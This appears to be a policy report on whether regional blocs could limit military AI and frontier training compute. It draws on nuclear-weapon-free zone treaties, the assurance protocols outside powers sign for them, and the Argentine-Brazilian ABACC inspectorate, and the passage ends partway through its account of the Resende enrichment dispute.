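# Regional and coalition limits on military AI and on the computing power used to train frontier models

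## What a bloc can limit, and the terms used

International limits on artificial intelligence can restrict how people use it, for instance by banning weapons that choose their own targets. They can also restrict what goes into making it, above all the computing power that developers use to train the largest models. No worldwide agreement of either kind exists, and one would need the United States and China, which have by far the strongest AI industries. What can a smaller group of states achieve by limiting AI while those two countries stay outside the group?

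A bloc is a group of states that accept common rules. Its members may share a region, as in Latin America or the European Union, or an interest, as in a coalition of countries that supply chip-making equipment. An outside power is a non-member state that can defeat or support the bloc's limits. As of early December 2026, no regional treaty limiting military AI or training compute appears to be in force. There are older nuclear treaties that might serve as models, some European and national law, political declarations without legal force, and several drafts that no government has adopted. These differ a good deal in weight and are easy to confuse.

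### Uses and inputs

Military AI covers everything that armed forces do with AI, from logistics and decision support to weapons. For example, a drone might find vehicles with a camera and strike them only after an operator approves each strike. Without the approval step, the same drone is an autonomous weapon, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A technician can remove that step with a software update that changes nothing on the outside of the aircraft. Much also depends on commanders, who decide how long such a weapon may operate and over what area. A limit on uses therefore restricts software and conduct, and counting drones does not show whether anyone is complying with it.

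Most of this technology is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Software that recognises lorries for a toll operator can recognise them for an artillery battery. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports on five regional consultations that governments held on military AI in 2025, from Seoul to Nairobi. Participants repeatedly raised dual-use as a difficulty, along with the spread of AI-enabled capabilities to non-state armed groups. They also recognised that private firms shape military systems through design choices, data practices and maintenance. A limit on uses would therefore have to cover many decisions that companies make before any army receives the system.

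Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Those operations run on specialised chips, which people can count but, unlike model files, cannot copy. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A large training run needs many of these chips for a long time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of AI compute as thousands of chips running for several months, which excludes universities and small firms.

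Compute, however, is only a stand-in for what governments worry about. Baker and colleagues concede that even if inspectors could prove that a developer stayed under some number of operations, a separate analysis would be needed to establish that the number had anything to do with the danger. There is some reason to doubt that it does. Stanford HAI cites a small open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thanks to better selection and cleaning of its training data. A limit on training also doesn't restrict finished models that arrive from abroad.

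### Three kinds of limit

Most obviously, a bloc can bind its own members. They can agree not to buy or field autonomous weapons, or not to train models above a certain size. Neighbours benefit from this whatever the great powers do, because none of them has to arm against the others. But a state that holds back alone may put itself at a strategic disadvantage, as Baker and colleagues note, and for some risks it gains little safety. If a carelessly developed model made it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction, the countries that had declined to build such a model would be in danger too.

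A bloc can also set conditions for outsiders who want its market or its goods. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an analysis of what countries such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU can still decide for themselves, observes that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies. Europe, Japan and South Korea also supply lithography systems (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), high-bandwidth memory and much else on which American AI hardware depends. Brookings advises against using these positions as leverage, because that would invite a confrontation. Washington could attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage governments from taking part. Such conditions also work far better on companies than on foreign armed forces, which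 are not selling anything and so have no commercial reason to follow European rules.

The states in a bloc also have jurisdiction over what outsiders do on their territory, such as renting or building data centres, stationing troops or testing weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government has pushed back on the allegations and Moonshot has not responded to them, so the facts remain unsettled. But if a company can train a model on machines in a country where it has no staff, that country's government can make rules about who rents those machines, and it does not need the consent of Washington or Beijing. A host state can also forbid autonomous weapons at a foreign military base,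 but this is harder to enforce because in practice it may have to take the visiting force's word that it has complied.

### Promises, protocols and checks

An assurance is an outside power's formal promise to respect a bloc's limits, for instance by not using a given weapon against its members. (Specialists in military AI, and Afina's report, also use "assurance" in an unrelated sense, for the testing and documentation that give a buyer confidence in a system.) A bloc usually asks for assurances in a protocol, a separate instrument attached to a treaty, which outside powers can sign without becoming members. The protocol is separate because a state that intends to keep a weapon cannot join a treaty that forbids members to have it, but may be willing to promise not to use it against them.

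Assurances differ in legal force. A protocol binds the states that ratify it under international law, while a joint statement by two presidents is a political pledge that the next president can drop. A signatory may attach reservations to either, which are written exceptions to its terms.

Verification is how parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. It can involve inspectors, satellite images, meters, informants or spies, and a treaty may provide for a great deal of it or none. It matters partly because states may refuse to agree to limits at all, Baker and colleagues argue, if they cannot trust others to keep to the same limits. For compute, they divide the work into checking that owners use their chips as declared and checking that there is no undeclared use. The second task includes searching for hidden capacity, meaning AI chips that nobody has declared to inspectors.

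### Counting training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, with the stroke, is something else: the number of such operations that a chip or cluster performs in a second. One is like distance and the other like speed. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the standard way of getting from hardware to total compute:

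training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they deliver in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or one another. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models when the true figure is unknown.

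Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent: an amount of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision usual in training. The conversion, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it, divides a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, with both measured on 8-bit numbers. (Those are coarser numbers than developers mostly train with, so the ratio is a convention for comparing chips and not a measure of training speed.)

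Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. They perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30% utilisation, the same run takes about 39 days. A developer with fewer chips can reach the same total by running them for longer. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips would take a little over nine months.

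EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The rule may impose duties, as in the EU, or prohibit exceeding the threshold. A threshold of the second kind is a compute cap, which so far exists only in proposals.

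Real examples suggest that the assumptions above are about right. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's guidance, a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time and came to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is just under half of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, or somewhat above 40% utilisation. An older model gives a sense of how far the field has moved. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, applies the formula to iGPT-L, an image model from 2020 whose developer reported roughly 2,500 days of work on V100 chips. At 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip and 30% utilisation, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the European threshold.

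A second method needs no knowledge of the hardware. For a standard language model, one multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, then by six. The six comes from two operations per parameter for each forward pass through the model, tripled to allow for the backward pass, in which the model learns. Another case in PPC Land's report, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The method is convenient for a developer who has the records, but an outsider will more often have to calculate from the chips used.

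The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is modest by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. A training run at the European threshold also uses very little of the world's hardware. Stanford HAI puts global capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the 10,000 in the example are roughly one in 1,700.

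### Where the chips are

Most of that hardware is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78% of newly acquired compute for the first half of 2026. The report adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but that many of them are less powerful.

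The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. Even a large correction would leave China far behind the United States. But it would matter more to an inspector, because several hundred thousand untracked chips are enough for dozens of runs like the one above.

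The AI compute in a country may belong to a foreign company. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and not all of it is in the United States. American companies therefore control part of the 18% located outside the two leading countries, even where a local government has jurisdiction over the building.

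If a bloc without the United States or China caps its members' training runs, it therefore limits only a small part of the world's frontier development. That part does include some large projects. Brookings reports that Noetra, a Japanese venture backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Even if each chip performed no better than an H100, the cluster could reach 10^25 FLOP in under eleven days. But the chips are American, and the US government retains some control over them. Brookings gives an example of how abruptly dependence on American technology can disrupt access. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

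Many of the states that might form a bloc are more interested in building AI than in limiting it. *Capability club*, a policy paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), urges the EU and countries such as Canada, India and Japan to pool their resources. It finds that most of them currently have little interest in joint regulation, and recommends starting with development.

A regional ban on autonomous weapons would restrict something its members could do, whereas a cap on training compute would mostly restrict an activity that takes place elsewhere. Target-recognition software for a drone can run on a small onboard processor, and armies without a frontier data centre can buy the finished weapon. Even with a ban, an outside power could still bring such weapons into the region or use them against it.

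How useful a limit is depends on three things: whom it binds, and whether it rests on a treaty, a domestic law or only a statement; what the outside powers have promised, and with which exceptions; and how the others would find out if somebody broke the rule. The same three things matter for a nuclear treaty of the 1960s and a draft cap on training compute.

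## Nuclear-weapon-free zones and the promises of outside powers

In 1967, Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in an inhabited region. The states in such a zone agree by treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their territory. Four more regional treaties followed: Rarotonga for the South Pacific (1985), Bangkok for South-East Asia (1995), Pelindaba for Africa (1996) and a treaty for Central Asia (2006). Together with Mongolia, which declared itself nuclear-weapon-free on its own in 1992, the zones cover more than a hundred states and most of the Southern Hemisphere, according to *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026).

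All the states with nuclear weapons are outside these zones. Each treaty therefore comes with protocols for the five nuclear-weapon states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The promises these five have made and withheld give some idea of what a bloc that limits AI could expect from outside powers.

### The Treaty of Tlatelolco

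Members of Tlatelolco may not develop, acquire, possess, test or use nuclear weapons, or let anyone else place them on their soil. The ban on placement, which all five zone treaties include, goes further than the NPT. The NPT allows a nuclear-weapon state to station its weapons in a country that has none, provided that it keeps control of them. A region could therefore host nuclear weapons even if none of its governments owned any, as Kane and Opatowski (2025) point out in *The Role of Extraregional States in the Middle East WMD-Free Zone*, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

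Members keep their right to civilian nuclear power. All 33 have accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Argentina and Brazil also run a joint inspectorate.

Most treaties take effect on a single date, once enough states have ratified. Pelindaba needed 28 ratifications, which took until 2009. Tlatelolco took effect for each state separately. In principle, it was to wait for every country in the region and for the outside powers concerned, but a government could waive those conditions and bind itself at once. Enough did so for the treaty to start operating in 1969. Cuba, the last to join, ratified in 2002. A bloc that wanted to limit AI could copy this arrangement, since it lets willing states begin without giving hesitant ones a veto. The early members would have to accept that their neighbours might not be bound for some years.

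The treaty also set up an agency, OPANAL, with a general conference of all members, a smaller council and a permanent secretariat. OPANAL is mainly a place to talk, while the IAEA inspects the reactors. Any member can raise a concern at OPANAL's regular meetings, or sooner if it is urgent. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that governments in the region tend to go there first when a nuclear question comes up.

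Other zones operate with less institutional support. The African commission opened its secretariat only in 2015 and is short of staff, and the reports it receives from governments vary widely in quality. The Central Asian states have no permanent body and have had trouble retrieving documents they signed. However, they require every member to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives the agency's inspectors wider access. A regional treaty can evidently work with a very small organisation if a capable inspectorate already exists elsewhere.

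Tlatelolco has two protocols for outside states. Under Additional Protocol I, states that control territory inside the zone commit to keep that territory free of nuclear weapons. All four such states have ratified it: the United Kingdom in 1969, the Netherlands in 1971, the United States in 1981 and France in 1992. Under Additional Protocol II, the nuclear-weapon states promise to respect the zone, not to contribute to violations of the treaty, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Diplomats call this last promise a negative security assurance, because the state giving it promises only to refrain from something, not to come to anyone's aid.

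### Which powers have made the promise

Each of the later treaties has a protocol with a similar assurance. The ratification years below come from Kane and Opatowski, and Samuel and colleagues list the same powers as having ratified as of April 2026.

| Treaty | Members that have ratified the treaty | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco (Latin America and the Caribbean) | 33 | 1974 | 1974 | 1979 | 1969 | 1971 |
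| Rarotonga (South Pacific) | 14 | 1988 | 1996 | 1988 | 1997 | Signed 1996, not ratified |
| Bangkok (South-East Asia) | 11 | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| Pelindaba (Africa) | 43 | 1997 | 1996 | 2011 | 2001 | Signed 1996, not ratified |
| Central Asia | 5 | 2015 | 2014 | 2015 | 2015 | Signed 2014, not ratified |

Outside powers have made 17 of the 25 possible ratifications. Three of the missing eight are by the United States, and the other five are for the South-East Asian zone. A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it should not act against the treaty's purpose, but it has not accepted the promise itself.

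The dates also suggest that powers ratify when the promise requires them to give up little. Rarotonga has a further protocol against nuclear testing, which mattered a great deal in the South Pacific because France was testing there. France ratified in 1996, the year it ended its tests. But powers don't always ratify even when they would give up little. Samuel and colleagues treat the American record on Rarotonga as a case of partial support even where ratification would have had few strategic drawbacks. The Pacific governments have been cautious about pressing Washington because they see little to gain from the friction.

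### Why the Bangkok protocol stalled

South-East Asian governments asked for more than the other regions did, and the first difficulty was the area covered. The Bangkok Treaty and its protocol apply to members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones as well as their territory. Under the law of the sea, a country's own waters, called the territorial sea, extend 12 nautical miles from its coast. Its exclusive economic zone extends from there to 200 nautical miles. The country controls fishing and seabed resources in that zone, but foreign ships keep much of the freedom they have on the high seas. The area covered by the treaty includes some of the world's busiest shipping routes, such as the Strait of Malacca, and parts of the South China Sea that China claims.

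The wording of the assurance made the zone's area matter more. In other regions, the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against members. Under the Bangkok protocol, they would also promise not to use them anywhere within the zone. As Kane and Opatowski explain, a nuclear power could not then use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power's forces there or launch one from the zone's waters at a target elsewhere. In effect, South-East Asian governments were asking the great powers to restrict how they might fight each other, a much bigger request than asking them not to use nuclear weapons against small countries. Several powers also objected that the promise would protect states that had not joined.

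The third dispute was about transit. Under the treaty, a member decides whether to admit a foreign ship "upon being notified", and the powers took this to imply that they must announce their warships. All five refuse to confirm or deny which of their ships carry nuclear weapons.

By January 2012, the United States said the two sides had resolved their long-standing differences over the text. In the economic zones, the revised protocol reportedly applies only a ban on dumping radioactive waste. It also reportedly lets each member decide on port visits and limits the assurance to the members themselves. A separate memorandum would protect one power's territorial claims. But the powers planned to attach reservations, which some South-East Asian governments would not accept. The members also have not decided whether the powers may sign one at a time or must sign as a group.

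Officials and experts who spoke to Samuel and colleagues also gave less technical reasons. One view was that the South-East Asian governments had consulted the nuclear powers too little before 1995. Negotiations with those powers are also led by the chair of ASEAN, the regional association, who changes every year and has many other duties. China has reportedly pledged to sign without reservations, and the United States is rumoured to be interested, but nobody suggested that they were close to signing.

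Members have nevertheless kept their commitments under the treaty without needing the protocol, and the region has had no nuclear weapons since 1995.

### What the reservations take back

Besides reservations, outside powers issue interpretive statements, which are only supposed to explain how they read the text but can differ little from reservations in practice. The Treaty of Tlatelolco forbids reservations to Protocol II, so the powers issued statements that, according to Kane and Opatowski, may amount to reservations.

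Most of these exceptions concern self-defence. The United Kingdom, for example, will not consider itself bound under Rarotonga or Pelindaba if a member attacks it, its forces or its allies "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon State". The American statement on Tlatelolco is similar. France's exception is broader because nothing in the protocols may impair its right of self-defence under the UN Charter, whether or not the attacker has a nuclear-armed partner. Some of the terms are also vague, since a nuclear power's "support" for an attack could mean troops or only money and supplies.

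Other exceptions depend on the behaviour of third parties. China reserved the right to reconsider its promises to the South Pacific if other nuclear powers or treaty members grossly violate the treaty and endanger Chinese security. A small island state could in theory lose China's assurance because of something the United States did. The United Kingdom reserved the right to withdraw its promises to African and Central Asian states if the spread of other weapons of mass destruction makes this necessary.

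Russia's exception for Central Asia applies to fairly ordinary conduct. Russia does not regard the protocol as binding if a member lets in ships or aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. The treaty leaves decisions on such visits to the member. And since the visiting power will not say what is on board, the host may have no way to know whether it still has Russia's assurance. (American policy since the end of the Cold War has been to keep nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, which makes the problem smaller than it sounds.)

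Even with these exceptions, the assurance still protects a state that keeps the treaty, attacks nobody and avoids military cooperation with nuclear powers. That protection has value, but such a state was never likely to be the target of a nuclear attack.

### Ships, bases and allies

None of the five treaties specifically forbids nuclear-armed ships from passing through the zone. The law of the sea gives foreign ships, including warships, a right of "innocent passage" through territorial waters so long as they keep moving and do not threaten the coastal state. The nuclear powers have insisted on keeping that right. Tlatelolco has no provision on transit because Latin American governments could not agree on a ban and the United States objected that one would conflict with passage through the Panama Canal.

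Innocent passage does not cover port visits, and the later treaties let each member decide whether to allow them. In the South Pacific, Australia admits nuclear-capable ships and New Zealand refuses nuclear-armed ones. Some governments worried during the negotiations that, without a time limit, a long visit could amount to stationing. After New Zealand turned away an American warship, the United States withdrew its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the alliance between those two countries and Australia.

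At a foreign base, a ban on nuclear weapons depends largely on the outside power's consent. The United States has held Guantánamo Bay, in Cuba, since 1903, and Cuba has no control over what happens there. But the United States accepted in 1981 that Protocol I covers the base, so the ban applies there through an American promise. When Cuba signed the treaty in 1995, it warned that its continued membership would depend on a solution to the dispute over the base.

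African governments included Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean with a large American base, on the map of the Pelindaba zone. Mauritius claims the island, and a note on the map said that including it did not settle who owned it. The United Kingdom, which administered the island, accepted no obligations there, and the United States took the same view. Russia then declared that it would not be bound in territories where nuclear powers have bases, or where other powers consider themselves exempt. In May 2025, the United Kingdom signed an agreement to hand the Chagos Islands, including Diego Garcia, to Mauritius and lease back the base for 99 years. Kane and Opatowski do not think this changes the position under the treaty. The African commission still has no settled procedure for taking up such matters with outside states.

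Members of a zone may also be allied with a nuclear power. Three of the five Central Asian states have a defence pact with Russia, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States suspected that the pact would allow Russia to deploy nuclear weapons in the region. After consultations in 2013, Russia and the Central Asian states jointly clarified that it would not. France and the United Kingdom then ratified the protocol and recorded that understanding in accompanying statements.

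The negotiators of the Treaty of Rarotonga avoided the difficulty in the northern Pacific by leaving out most of the islands with American security arrangements. The Marshall Islands, one of those left out, joined in March 2025.

### Whether the promises are worth having

Samuel and colleagues' case for the zones does not depend heavily on assurances from outside powers. Governments in a working zone do not have to plan for a neighbour's bomb, and outside powers do not build up arsenals on their territory. Latin American states can spend their attention and money on other things, and they have more influence in disarmament talks as a group of 33. On this view, restraint comes mostly from the members themselves, and the promises of outside powers are a useful addition.

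The report relies on consultations with people who work on the zones, and the British government paid for it, so we should expect a fairly favourable account. It is also hard to test whether the assurances work, because no country, inside a zone or outside one, has been attacked with nuclear weapons since 1945. There is better evidence for a more modest benefit, which is that negotiating a protocol makes powers state their positions on the record. Without the Central Asian protocol, for instance, Russia would have had less reason to clarify what its defence pact allowed.

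Sceptics usually bring up the Budapest Memorandum of 1994. The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia gave Ukraine assurances about its sovereignty and territorial integrity, and Ukraine transferred the nuclear weapons on its soil to Russia. Russia invaded in 2014 and argued that the memorandum was essentially a promise about nuclear weapons, which it had not used. When the United States and the United Kingdom were accused of failing to send military help, they replied that they had never promised any. American negotiators had chosen the word "assurances" over "guarantees" to avoid suggesting a legal commitment.

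Kane and Opatowski report that the episode left a strong impression on some Middle Eastern states, which also mention the fate of Muammar Gaddafi after Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Budapest is an imperfect test of the zone protocols, because the protocols are treaties that states ratify and the promise Russia broke was about borders. The more relevant lesson is that a negative assurance obliges nobody to help the victim of a breach, so a power's reasons to keep its promise are its own interests and the embarrassment a breach would cause. Both probably favoured keeping the promise in the nuclear case, because powers had strong reasons not to use nuclear weapons against small non-nuclear states anyway.

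### A protocol for an AI zone

How much of this would carry over to AI? The protocol below is this report's own illustration and not a text that any government has proposed. Suppose that a bloc has banned certain autonomous weapons and capped training runs on its territory. It asks each outside power to promise:

1. not to use, or threaten to use, the autonomous weapons listed in an annex against any member;
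2. not to station those weapons on a member's territory, including at foreign bases;
3. not to carry out training runs above the bloc's compute cap in data centres on members' territory, and not to let companies under its jurisdiction do so.

The first promise copies the assurance in Tlatelolco's Protocol II, but a breach would be harder to prove than a breach of the nuclear version, which everyone would know about. If a drone destroys a lorry, the wreckage doesn't show whether an operator approved the strike, and the attacker can say that one did. The annex would help to settle which weapons the promise covers, but if the same aircraft can operate with or without human approval, listing it by name would either ban too much or fail to address whether a human approves its strikes.

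Outside powers would also be giving up weapons they expect to use. Nuclear weapons are a last resort, but an army with autonomous drones may want to use them even in a small war. A self-defence exception as broad as France's would remove most of the promise, because governments that go to war nearly always claim self-defence. A narrower exception, limited to attacks that a member carries out together with another military power, would preserve more of it.

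An AI agreement would also have to settle who should sign. Five states could give the nuclear assurance because only five had the weapons when Latin American governments drew up Tlatelolco's protocols, or soon afterwards. Under the treaty, a new nuclear power's arrival would suspend it until that power ratified Protocol II. New nuclear powers did appear, but members kept applying the treaty. With AI, new powers would appear far more often. The technical, industrial and financial barriers to developing an AI-enabled drone are lower than those to building a nuclear warhead, according to bin Nasser in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Regional Security*, and armed groups could acquire cheap drones too. An assurance from Washington and Beijing would not bind a hostile neighbour or a militia.

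The second promise resembles the ban on stationing and the American commitment over Guantánamo. It would keep out weapons that are autonomous by design and that a host could recognise. But while the owner of a nuclear warhead must store and guard it somewhere, the software that makes a drone autonomous can arrive over a network on the day of an attack. A foreign force could also keep its targeting software on computers at home and send instructions to aircraft in the zone, or launch the aircraft from outside it. In any of these cases, an inspection of the base the week before might find nothing wrong. Powers that will not tell a host whether a ship carries nuclear weapons are also unlikely to let it examine their military software.

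Like the protocols to Rarotonga and Pelindaba that prohibit nuclear tests, the third promise commits an outside power not to carry out a particular activity at a particular place. This part of the analogy works best, because a large data centre is a fixed installation where the host could impose the cap without any protocol. The outside power's signature would mainly help with companies that rent machines from abroad, perhaps through an intermediary, since their home government may be able to identify the real customer and penalise it.

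A test ban protected Pacific islanders from fallout, which was worst near the test, but the effects of a dangerous AI model don't depend on where its developer trained it. A company can still offer users in the zone a model trained elsewhere, and somebody can bring in a copy of the model's weights (the file that holds its parameters) on a disk. A bloc could make rules about the use of such models, but it would need a different promise from outsiders, and copied weights would be very hard to keep out.

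The powers would have less reason to sign, too. They already wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and each state that joined a zone reduced that risk. They have no comparable agreement to keep military AI to themselves. Bin Nasser observes that all the permanent members of the UN Security Council treat the Middle East as a lucrative market for arms and military technology. They would lose sales if the region banned autonomous weapons.

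So the training clause is worth trying first, because the host can enforce most of it alone. The promise not to use autonomous weapons would have some value as a public commitment that members could cite after a suspected breach, but members would be unwise to reduce their defences in exchange for it.

### AI and the proposed Middle East zone

The Middle East is the region where governments might most easily add AI to an existing negotiation. In 1995, the parties to the NPT called for a zone there free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems. States now discuss the zone at an annual conference in New York but have no treaty yet. Their working assumption is that it would include the 22 members of the Arab League, Iran and Israel. The old disagreements over assurances have already come up. Iran wants the assurances to be unconditional and irrevocable, while Russia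 has repeated its usual reservations.

UNIDIR published bin Nasser's study of what AI might mean for this zone, though the views in it are his own. He advises against adding AI to the negotiations. No other proposed zone covers all three kinds of weapon, and he thinks the project is difficult enough already. He also thinks it is probably too early to add AI, since the rest of the world is still working out how AI affects security and arms-control specialists have suggested few ways to control it. He recommends that governments in the region that want to discuss AI do so in a separate process, which could still inform the talks on the zone.

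His objection to combining the two applies mainly to the Middle East. Latin American states already have their nuclear treaty, so they would not be putting one at risk. His point about timing is harder to answer, but waiting is also risky. He expects military AI to set off an arms race in the region, and describes governments that are already investing in civilian AI partly for its possible military uses. Saudi Arabia has announced a $40 billion AI fund, and it and the United Arab Emirates are investing in chips and data centres. Rules about who may train what in those data centres would be easier to agree on before companies start using them.

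In the meantime, bin Nasser recommends that governments write national strategies for AI, including its military use, and train people who could later negotiate about it. He takes the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a model. Technical specialists worked on that treaty before governments were ready to agree to it, so the means to carry it out were in place by the time governments were ready.

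## Regional nuclear inspectors in Argentina, Brazil and Europe

Technical specialists in Argentina and Brazil also started work before their governments were ready to sign an agreement. In July 1990, officials asked them to write a single set of accounting rules for nuclear material in both countries, and for months nobody mentioned an international treaty. By the end of 1991, the two countries had a joint inspectorate, in which inspectors from each country check the other's plants.

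A bloc that limited AI would have no equivalent of the IAEA and would have to build its own inspectorate, so the experience of the few regional nuclear inspectorates matters.

### How two rivals opened their plants

The rivalry went back to 1951, when Argentina's president, Juan Perón, falsely claimed that his scientists had mastered nuclear fusion. Brazil responded by setting up a research programme, according to Squassoni and Fite in *Brazil as Litmus Test*. In 1975, it ordered a complete set of fuel plants from West Germany, including one for enriching uranium. Such equipment is dual-use, meaning it can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge write that each country doubted that the other's programme was peaceful. Argentina had good reason for doubt, because the Brazilian military did at one point try to develop nuclear weapons, as José Sarney,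 Brazil's president in the late 1980s, confirmed in 2005.

Argentina and Brazil returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and visits to each other's nuclear plants followed. Marco Marzo of ABACC, the joint inspectorate, described the visits in a talk around 1996, recorded in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. A Brazilian delegation toured Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentine experts visited Brazil's centrifuge plant at Iperó some months later. In January 1991, the governments exchanged lists of their facilities and nuclear material and began trial inspections, before signing the bilateral agreement in Guadalajara that July.

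In their agreement, Argentina and Brazil promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also adopted the specialists' rules as the Common System of Accounting and Control, and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to apply them. The rules cover military sites, and inspectors made unannounced visits to a Brazilian enrichment plant on a navy base. Marzo said these visits caused many practical difficulties with the military hierarchy and with secret installations nearby.

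ABACC had about 70 inspectors when Marzo spoke, half from each country, and none were permanent staff. Governments suggested names, a commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians approved a list, and ABACC's secretariat called on inspectors when needed. It tried to send them in pairs. One knew nuclear accounting and checked the records, while the other had worked in the same kind of plant and would notice changes to the design. The inspectors carried out 11 inspections in 1992 and 144 in 1995, across 67 facilities and other locations.

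### Balancing the books

ABACC's main method resembles a shop's stocktaking. Operators record every delivery and shipment of nuclear material, and from time to time they measure what they have. The gap between the two is called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (last measured stock + additions − removals) − stock measured now

Suppose a plant measures 1,000 kg of uranium in January, then receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. Its books should show 1,050 kg. If inspectors find 1,047 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Some gap is normal because scales are imprecise and material sticks to the inside of pipes, so inspectors check whether the gap is larger than such causes can explain. They also compare the amount one plant recorded shipping with the amount the next plant measured on arrival, so a thief would have to falsify both sets of records.

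Two governments that inspect only each other could agree to overlook something, and outsiders would have little way of knowing. In December 1991, Argentina, Brazil and ABACC therefore signed an agreement with the IAEA, usually called the Quadripartite Agreement, which took effect in 1994. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), ABACC keeps the central accounts and sends the IAEA monthly updates along with its inspection reports. The IAEA checks ABACC's findings and takes independent measurements. Both agencies draw their samples from the same randomly chosen items.

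The agreement requires the two agencies to reach independent conclusions and to avoid duplicating each other's work. Marzo thought these requirements conflicted. In the early years, five or six inspectors might turn up at a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of material, and each agency put its own seal on the same equipment.

The IAEA's board can demand urgent action from Argentina or Brazil. If the board cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, it can report this to the UN Security Council, and the state cannot take that finding to arbitration. A government may object to a particular inspector, but if repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the board considers the matter.

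ABACC has a clean record. In its annual report for 2015, for example, ABACC (2017) said it had found no sign of diversion or non-compliance. But the two governments it was inspecting had already decided against building nuclear weapons, so nobody knows how well it would detect determined cheating. (A former head of Brazil's atomic energy agency claimed that the military continued the country's weapons programme for a time after the government ended it, but the Brazilian government denied this.) ABACC's achievement was to let each country see that the other had stopped its weapons work.

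### The dispute over Resende

In 2004, Brazil was about to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need a few per cent, and weapons need around 90%. Centrifuges raise this share by spinning uranium gas, and operators connect many centrifuges into groups called cascades.

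When IAEA inspectors came in April, Brazilian officials let them monitor uranium arriving at and leaving the plant but barred them from seeing many of the centrifuge components, the Arms Control Association reported. Brazil said it was protecting trade secrets. Its centrifuges had two magnetic bearings where others had one, which Brazil considered a significant commercial advantage. It also reportedly feared that two hours would not be enough time to cover the sensitive parts before an inspection. The IAEA wanted a better view to be sure nobody was diverting material to weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

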